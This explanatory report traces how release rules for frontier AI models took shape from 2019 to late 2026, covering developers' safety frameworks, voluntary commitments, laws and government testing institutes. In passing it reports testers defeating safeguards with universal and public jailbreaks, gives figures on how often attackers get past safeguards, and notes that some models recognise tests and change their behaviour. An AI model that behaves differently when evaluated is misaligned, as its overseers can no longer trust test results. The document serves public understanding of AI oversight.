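# How release rules for frontier AI models are being set, 2019 to December 2026

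## What a release is and who can stop one

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. Before the public can use one, someone has to decide how to test it, who gets it first and whether to release it. Until 2023, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made those decisions alone for the models they built. Since then, governments have set up institutes to test models, companies have signed agreements, and legislatures in Europe and the United States have passed laws. In June 2026, the US government used an export-control order to make Anthropic suspend access to a model.

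Developers build a frontier model in two main steps. In pre-training, a network of simple computing units processes billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the strengths of its internal connections. These strengths are stored as numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. These requirements keep the number of developers small.

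### From internal use to open weights

Release is a matter of degree. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) described six levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open, and argued that each choice trades the risk of misuse against the concentration of power in a few companies. The stages below follow the usual order, but some models never leave the company, and some developers go straight from testing to open weights.

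| Stage | Who can use the model | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff, and other AI systems it runs | Yes |
| Access for testers | Government institutes and outside specialists | Yes |
| Release to vetted users | Organisations that the developer, sometimes with a government, has approved | Yes, one organisation at a time |
| General availability | Anyone who signs up | Yes, at a cost to customers who rely on the model |
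| Open weights | Anyone with a copy | No |

Outsiders know least about internal use. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, defined it as making a system available exclusively to its developer. They expected companies to keep some of their strongest models internal permanently, because a model that speeds up AI research is a valuable private advantage. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, deliberately dropped the word "exclusively", so their definition also covers internal use that continues after a public launch. A model that anyone can buy may also be producing training data for its successor or maintaining the developer's own systems. For example, OpenAI's researchers used the coding model Codex to debug a training run for Codex releases.

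Testers come from independent groups or government bodies, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, a centre in the US Commerce Department. How much they learn depends on what the developer lets them see. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave both government bodies non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen requests and answers. The testers found ways around the filters, including "universal jailbreaks" (prompts that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request), and the companies used the findings to strengthen them.

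Vetted users and the general public both reach a model through an app, a website or a programming interface, while the weights stay on computers that the developer controls. The researcher Toby Shevlane called this structured access. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), it is attractive because the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. The developer can also correct a fault for all users with a single fix.

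A developer that releases a model's weights openly gives up this control. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take the model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has a copy can keep it, pass it on and alter it, including by retraining it to undo its refusals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern. Open weights also let researchers study the model closely, small firms adapt it to neglected languages, and users keep sensitive data on their own machines. If someone stole a closed model's weights, the developer would lose the same control without having chosen to. As of December 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recorded no confirmed public case of such a theft.

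### What a test before release measures

To measure dangerous capabilities, testers give a model tasks that are hard for people and record how many it completes. Contests between people are a convenient yardstick. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that an AI agent finished ahead of about 95% of the teams in a big hacking contest in 2025. Such results matter for release because developers have published safety frameworks, which name capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires. A high score is stronger evidence than a low one, because a model that fails might have succeeded with instructions or tools the testers didn't find.

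A safeguard is anything meant to keep users from a harmful capability, such as training that makes the model refuse, a filter or account monitoring. Testers measure its strength by attacking it. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. That figure depends heavily on the number of attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a safeguard that stopped 93% of single attempts would fail about half the time over ten attempts and almost every time over a hundred. Real attackers also learn as they go. A developer that can spot suspicious accounts and close them after a few tries therefore gets far more protection from the same filter than one that cannot.

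Models may also do things that no user asked for. The AAP release reports that some models can now tell a test from ordinary use and change their behaviour accordingly. Good behaviour or a low capability score in a test is then weaker evidence about what the model will do after release.

Developers who plan to publish a model's weights have to test it assuming that someone will remove its safeguards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends estimating the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. It recommends making this estimate before development starts, because there is evidence that the gap widens as models grow. OpenAI ran a related test on gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. It adversarially fine-tuned versions of the models and reported that they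 did not reach its high capability thresholds.

Lawmakers often want a measure that is available before any of these tests are run. Several laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer can calculate it in advance, and an official can check it against a fixed threshold. It is only a proxy for danger, and probably a worsening one, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes more of the recent capability gains to post-training and to extra computation when a model is used.

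### Five kinds of rule

One way to sort release rules is to ask what happens to a developer that ignores them.

A company that ignores its own policy breaks no law, and it can rewrite the policy. Such policies can still delay a release. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Outsiders can see whether a model is on sale, but they can check little else. Anthropic had also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, complains that the company's own documents are the only source for both the old date and the new one. The post grants that something in the schedule probably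 changed, since Anthropic had mentioned a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

A voluntary commitment is a promise a company makes to someone else, such as the accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Breaking such a promise violates no statute, but it may still harm the company indirectly. In a note to clients, *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. The advice makes sense if a public promise can later be used as evidence that the company misled someone.

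Disclosure and notification duties are legally binding, and a developer that ignores one can face a penalty, but the authority that receives the documents has no power over the launch. According to Tam in *United States*, California's frontier AI act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Charnock and colleagues note that the act also requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries. These duties make a dangerous release easier to notice and criticise, but they do not stop it.

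In a government review without veto, officials examine a model before release, but the developer may release it whatever they find. The US framework of June 2026, as written, is a review of this kind. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and one clause rules out using the order to create a mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the government's coverage may have a gap if a major developer declines to take part.

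A licence requirement makes release illegal until an authority approves it, so an official who does nothing keeps the model off the market. Many countries regulate new medicines this way. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) came close to proposing a licence by including testing and auditing among five principles for US legislation. According to the summary of the essay in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), a regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. This would amount to a licence only if developers had to wait for the tests to finish before launching. Otherwise, the regulator would have only the power to block a release.

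### A request that is hard to refuse

Suppose a government asks a developer to hold a model back for a month while officials look at it. In its letter, the government describes the request as voluntary, but it also buys the developer's products, and other officials in it can restrict exports or open investigations. The letter's wording makes this a review without veto, but nobody can classify it by what happens to a developer that refuses until one does.

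TechTarget (2026) questioned almost at once whether the American review would be voluntary in practice for companies that hold or want federal contracts. In late July, Hess (2026) still listed the question as open in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. In October, Conner (2026) wrote of a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* that OpenAI had said within days of the order that it would comply. That is poor evidence of whether the review is voluntary, because OpenAI would have said the same if it were afraid to refuse.

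There is a good argument for calling such a request a licence, because a developer that cannot risk refusing needs the government's approval. The argument against is that a licensing law usually has published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. A request backed by an unstated penalty may have none of these, which makes it weaker as law and possibly harsher in practice. The penalty would also be hard to prove, because a government can drop a supplier over price or quality, and an observer would have to show that the refusal was the reason. The best evidence would be a record of what happened to a developer that refused.

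### Speed and caution

All these rules have to balance releasing useful models quickly against holding back models that nobody can make safe. The conflict is partly commercial, and BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes companies weighing how quickly they can get to market against how thoroughly they test. Amodei sees a version of this conflict in his own company's strategy, since a leading developer can lead its rivals to adopt better practices but also accelerates the whole field by staying ahead.

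Delaying a model's release can make people less safe as well as cost money. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its systems or help a criminal break into them, and the hospital may remain vulnerable while it waits for access. This is a large part of the case for releasing a model to vetted users first. However, this approach can make everyone else wait longer. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that a 30-day government review can delay public release by more than 30 days, because public release typically follows the partner stage.

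The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term marginal risk for the danger a new model adds to what is already available. Assessing only marginal risk is not enough, because each release can add an acceptable amount while the total keeps growing.

The main turning points are these:

- **2019:** OpenAI releases its language model GPT-2 in stages.
- **2023:** Leading developers make voluntary commitments to the White House, and Britain hosts an AI Safety Summit.
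- **2024:** The European Union adopts its AI Act, and developers sign the Seoul safety commitments.
- **January 2026:** California's frontier AI act takes effect.
- **June 2026:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, and his administration makes Anthropic suspend access to a model.
- **2 August 2026:** The European Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act begin.
- **September 2026:** Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
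- **30 November 2026:** Anthropic discloses its pause on the general release of new advanced models.
- **31 December 2026:** The accord's signatories are due to have hired an external auditor, under dates in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).
- **January 2027:** New York's RAISE Act takes effect.
- **2028:** Annual independent audits begin in Illinois.

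## Developers set their own conditions, 2019 to early 2026

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release the full version. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam, so it published a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the training data. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It conceded that some researchers could build the model themselves, but expected the delay to limit how many did so at first and to leave more time for debate.

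### GPT-2 in four sizes

In May 2019, OpenAI replaced its refusal with a plan it called staged release. It would publish larger versions one at a time and study the effects of each before publishing the next. Meanwhile, it shared the two largest versions with selected partners who studied misuse and detection.

| Month in 2019 | Version published | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
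| February | 124 million parameters | Concern about misuse of the full model |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

Some of the partners' findings were worrying. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. By November, researchers at Cornell University had compared three versions of the model, which readers scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, from smallest to largest. OpenAI treated the small increase between the two largest versions as a reason to publish the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute had also retrained GPT-2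 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

OpenAI also built a detector, which caught about 95% of the full model's text. The company had said in August that a practical detector would probably need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. The difference matters because most text is written by people. If the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and GPT-2 wrote one text in a hundred, then out of 10,000 texts it would flag 95 synthetic ones and 495 human ones. About five out of six flagged texts would be human-written.

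The lack of observed misuse may mean that GPT-2 was never very dangerous or that the delay gave people time to prepare, and nobody had a comparison that could separate the two explanations. OpenAI also said that it could not know of every threat. The episode does show how much a delay depends on other developers. The company Hugging Face and the developers of a similar model called GROVER also held back their largest versions. But Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters by August, and other groups released models larger than GPT-2 before November. OpenAI kept to its plan anyway, partly to give later developers a complete example to learn from.

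OpenAI chose its own partners for GPT-2. A Stanford report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), warned that auditors in such partnerships may hesitate to publish unflattering results for fear of losing early access. It proposed that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, choose who receives a model early.

### Access that a developer can withdraw

OpenAI could not recall GPT-2's full weights after releasing them in November 2019. From 2020, it gave customers access to the successor, GPT-3, through an application programming interface (API), which let it watch for abuse and close accounts.

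This works only while the weights stay private. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights afterwards, but the weights leaked 12 days later, as Solaiman recounts.

Closing an account also comes after the first misuse. A blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that this is tolerable for models behind an API, because people will probably see small-scale misuse before any large-scale misuse happens. The argument is good for spam and much ordinary hacking, but weaker for a biological weapon, which someone may need to use only once. Dangers of this kind gave developers a reason to set conditions to meet before release.

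### Promises to governments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more joined later. The companies promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, to share information about risks and to protect the weights of unreleased models. They also promised to let outsiders report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, publish each model's capabilities and limits, study harms to society and build AI to help address major social problems.

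The promise to test mattered most for release. But the commitments set no level of danger at which a company had to hold a model back, so a company could test a model, find something alarming and still release it without violating them. They also covered only models more powerful than those already on the market.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each agreed to publish a framework stating the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This was the first time developers from several continents had jointly accepted a condition under which they would not release a model. However, each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether its models stayed below them.

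### From a threshold to a decision

Anthropic had already published a framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and OpenAI had followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. In a post on the RSP's history, Anthropic (2026) calls the link between thresholds and safeguards an "if-then" commitment. Such a commitment works in five steps, which OpenAI's treatment of hacking illustrates.

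OpenAI starts with a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is concerned with "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has two levels for cybersecurity:

- **High:** the model removes an existing bottleneck to large-scale cyber operations. For example, it automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws.
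- **Critical:** without human help, the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.

OpenAI then tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, gives it the best available tools and treats its score as a lower bound on its abilities. For automated tests, OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that the model may have crossed a threshold. If the results are unclear, it can add "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies.

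One type of automated test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI responded by planning as though every new model could reach High. An exercise score alone cannot establish whether a model has reached High, because High describes what a model could do to real targets. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews all the evidence and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

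For a model rated High, OpenAI must have safeguards against malicious users before release and controls against theft of the weights. To use the model widely inside the company, it must also have safeguards against the model acting harmfully on its own. The framework lets OpenAI choose its safeguards. OpenAI can argue that the model reliably refuses harmful requests, that monitors will catch abusers in time, or that only people it trusts have access. It must measure how well each safeguard works.

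The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the remaining risk of severe harm, but the framework doesn't give a number for how low that risk must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that nobody can tell what level of assurance would suffice. It also calls the High cyber threshold vague, since a model could make human hackers far more effective well before it automated their work. A numerical risk limit would be easier to check, but developers have little data for estimating the probability of a rare catastrophe, and a precise figure might create false confidence.

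In the final step, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or call for better safeguards. The company's leadership can accept or reject this advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outside specialists take part when OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and suitable testers are available, but nobody outside the company has a vote.

The rule for Critical is much stricter. OpenAI wrote that it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. It also said it expected to update the framework before any model got that far. But on 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical capability in an upcoming model, Astra. Eleven days later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging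 Face* (2026) reported that the update was still under way. OpenAI had paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), but it had not yet classified the model as Critical. Whether the "halt" rule already applied is debatable, because it covers models that have reached Critical and the framework gives no equally clear rule for one that might have.

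### Anthropic's thresholds for weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could help amateurs make known weapons, and CB-2 covers models that could help a serious programme invent new ones.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The company promises to keep protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections. These include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for approved users who need them, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security controls against theft.

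A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world able to guide them from design to deployment of a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Such a team might have, for instance, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Anthropic measures the model's contribution against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The fixed date keeps a series of small improvements from adding up unnoticed.

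For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two lists nearly match at CB-1 but differ widely at CB-2. There, Anthropic recommends that developers make it unlikely that even a well-resourced attacker could reliably jailbreak a model or cause catastrophe with stolen weights. For its own models, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of topics, and policy proposals for detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. An Anthropic model could therefore cross CB-2 and go on sale with weaker protections than Anthropic recommends for the industry.

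Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold has also proved difficult. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not show that the risk is high, because a real weapon also requires laboratory work. Anthropic supported a trial in a working laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

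The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement and approve a Risk Report, published every three to six months, which must explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify the remaining risks. This schedule is separate from product launches, but Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Outside review of the Risk Report becomes compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, asks for it, or if both a covered model can automate AI research and Anthropic has removed information that a safety researcher would need.

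### Five frameworks compared

Developers have borrowed from one another. OpenAI credits Meta with some of its criteria for choosing which risks to track, and OpenAI's reports on capabilities and safeguards are modeled on Anthropic's. The table gives the date of each version because companies revise these documents often. Anthropic had issued nine versions by July 2026, five of them in 2026.

| Company and version | What triggers stricter conditions | What the company promises then |
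|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | Safeguards at High; no further development at Critical until it has set a standard |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | CB-1, CB-2, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, or automated research | Its own plan for each threshold, with stricter recommendations for the industry |
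| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment | A safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough) for internal review |
| Meta, February 2025 | Help with specific catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attacks | No release at high risk and no further development at critical risk, until it has reduced the risk |
| xAI, August 2025 | Scores on set tests, such as answering 1 in 20 forbidden requests | Deployment only with scores below the limit |

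xAI's threshold is the easiest to check, because anyone with the test and the model can count the answers. But it measures how often the model refuses, and a model that refuses 99 requests in 100 may still be very dangerous to someone who finds a jailbreak. OpenAI avoids this problem by testing a version that rarely refuses, although the result then needs more interpretation. Meta's approach is closer to the harm itself, since it asks whether a model would let someone carry out a particular attack. It is also difficult to verify, because nobody can run the attack to find out.

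Reviewers for a July 2026 assessment by the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and Axios covered its assessment in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### What a careless rival changes

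Under its framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor.

The reasoning is that strict safeguards at one company achieve less when criminals can use another company's unprotected model. But if every developer had the same clause, the least careful one could pull down the standards of all the others, each staying slightly above it. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition. As worded, the Seoul promise has no exception for careless rivals, but a company could write one into its own thresholds, as OpenAI has in effect done.

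Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ended that unconditional pledge and separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

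Anthropic gave several reasons for dropping the pledge. Ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade anyone else to act when a model approached a threshold. Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards the old policy implied for future models might also be impossible for one company to put in place. The research organisation RAND had described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining those future safeguards loosely, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

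Its main argument was that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Whether the argument holds depends on the trade-off Amodei has acknowledged between setting rivals an example and speeding them up. The argument could be right, but Anthropic's commercial interest in the answer is a reason to want outside evidence.

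Version 3.4 still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. In one, it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research. In the other, all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, and Anthropic has to match them. Neither covers a close race in which at least one rival lacks strong safety measures, which is where a promise to pause would disadvantage Anthropic most. A model that crossed CB-2 but could not automate AI research would not trigger either promise. Anthropic may still choose to pause, as it did with its general releases in late 2026.

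The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) raises the concern in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other developers will use the change as an excuse, but it also sees a case for being honest about what one company can do. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave a personal defence of the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company could always revise the policy, and that it had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

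Karnofsky's point is a fair defence against the charge that Anthropic broke a binding promise, but it also shows how little outsiders could rely on the earlier pledge. A promise to pause is useful to rivals and governments if they can expect the company to keep it even when doing so hurts the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it had to make that choice. Keeping the pledge might have been worse, since a company that retains an impossible promise will eventually break or reinterpret it. Anthropic's conduct is at least easier to check against version 3.0.

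### Whether companies keep their commitments

In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) listed its own lapses, which companies rarely do. It reported that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some of the tasks the policy specified, and left out some basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities. One set of tests also did not establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal in each case.

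The lapses were small, and Anthropic disclosed them voluntarily, but it also changed several of the rules it had missed. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter one had led to rushed work, and dropped the fixed safety margin because nobody could yet estimate one reliably. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it also narrowed that level's security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger came from jailbreaks, which let many people misuse a model, rather than from theft by a few employees. Each change has a plausible reason, but if a company can adjust its policy to fit its practice, the policy is weak evidence of compliance.

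Outside studies have mostly had to work from public documents. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt such as "advances AI safety research". A company received a point if public documents showed that it had done what the excerpt described. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting unreleased weights, averaging 17%.

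These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it gets the same zero as a company with poor security, and companies have good reasons to withhold details that would help a thief. The low score for weights is therefore poor evidence that the weights were unprotected, but it does show that the public could not check one of the main promises.

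The Future of Life Institute's index relies more on judgement. A panel of experts grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, and the institute converts the grades to a scale on which 4.0 is an A. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with 2.66, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic received a C+ and the other two a C. The letter grades are an unreliable guide to the gaps between scores, since OpenAI missed a C+ by only 0.02 but received the same grade as Google DeepMind, which scored 0.27 lower.

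In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral all failed. Mistral came last, although it had signed the Seoul commitments.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave none of the nine companies more than a B- for safety frameworks alone, and five received a D or worse. The columns appear to follow overall rank, in which case Anthropic received the B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The highest grade for "existential safety", which concerns preparation for the most extreme risks, was a D+. As eWeek notes, these grades do not certify how safely any particular model behaves. They also reflect the priorities of an organisation that campaigns for stricter rules, so the ranking is probably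 more informative than the grades themselves.

By then, the law had begun to require published frameworks, and companies were writing compliance documents separate from their voluntary policies. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit California and European Union requirements. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has a similar compliance document alongside its RSP.

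## Government institutes test models before launch, 2023 to 2026

Most of what outsiders know about a developer's safety tests comes from the developer. In November 2023, around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the British and American governments each announced an institute to run its own tests on the models.

The UK AI Safety Institute had just over 30 staff in London when it first published test results in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. It had tested five language models that were already on the market. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, and none could carry out long, complex tasks without human supervision.

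The two institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI, or AISI) in February 2025. The Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. In the announcement, reported in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the Commerce Department complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. By October 2026, the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

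### What the agreements provide

The institutes get access to models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American ones in August 2024, and CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The new agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and do joint research with the developers. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that had not yet been released. Developers often gave it versions with weakened safeguards or none, similar to those OpenAI uses for its own capability tests. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

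Testing before launch also helps developers. Government testers may know things about weapons or foreign hackers that a company's staff cannot, and they can warn the developer of a fault while it is still easy to fix. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release.

Neither institute can demand a model or block its release, and this was still true in December 2026. AISI is a directorate of a government department, and Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* notes that, unlike a regulator, it does not approve or ban models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that only new legislation could let it compel a company to share one. The American remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*,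 covers voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the centre's parent body. The classified cyber benchmark created under Executive Order 14409 belongs to the National Security Agency.)

A test result can still affect a launch if the developer or officials with stronger powers act on it. But the institutes depend on developers for access, so they face the same pressure as the outside auditors in the Stanford report on foundation models.

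### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Both institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. They published a joint report that November, warning that their testing time was limited and that more time could have widened their findings and changed their conclusions.

The testers looked at biology, hacking, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards. They ran the same tasks on older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, to judge how much more the new one could do. On the British institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, the upgraded Claude succeeded 36% of the time, against 29% for the best older model. On the American institute's hacking tasks it scored 32.5%, slightly below the best older model's 35%. Both teams got past the safeguards they tested, in many cases with jailbreaks that were already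 public.

The two hacking results differ on whether the new model was the strongest yet. Both differences are small, and each institute chose its own tasks, so the safest reading is that the upgrade changed little. The jailbreak results were more worrying, but the model's abilities were still modest, so a user who got past its safeguards could not do much with it.

### Mythos and Astra

By 2026 the models could do much more. AISI now tests hacking ability partly on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to break into and take over. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it.

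AISI has since built harder ranges with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence body. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, describes its hardest range so far. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in.

| Cyber range | Model | Attempts that finished the attack |
|---|---|---|
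| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first result | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later result | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The rise from three to six could easily be luck. If Mythos Preview had a success rate of about 45% both times, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. A real improvement could also have been quite small. In a chain of 32 equally hard and independent steps, raising the success rate on each step from about 96% to about 98% would roughly double the number of complete attacks. This is one reason results on long tasks can jump from one model to the next.

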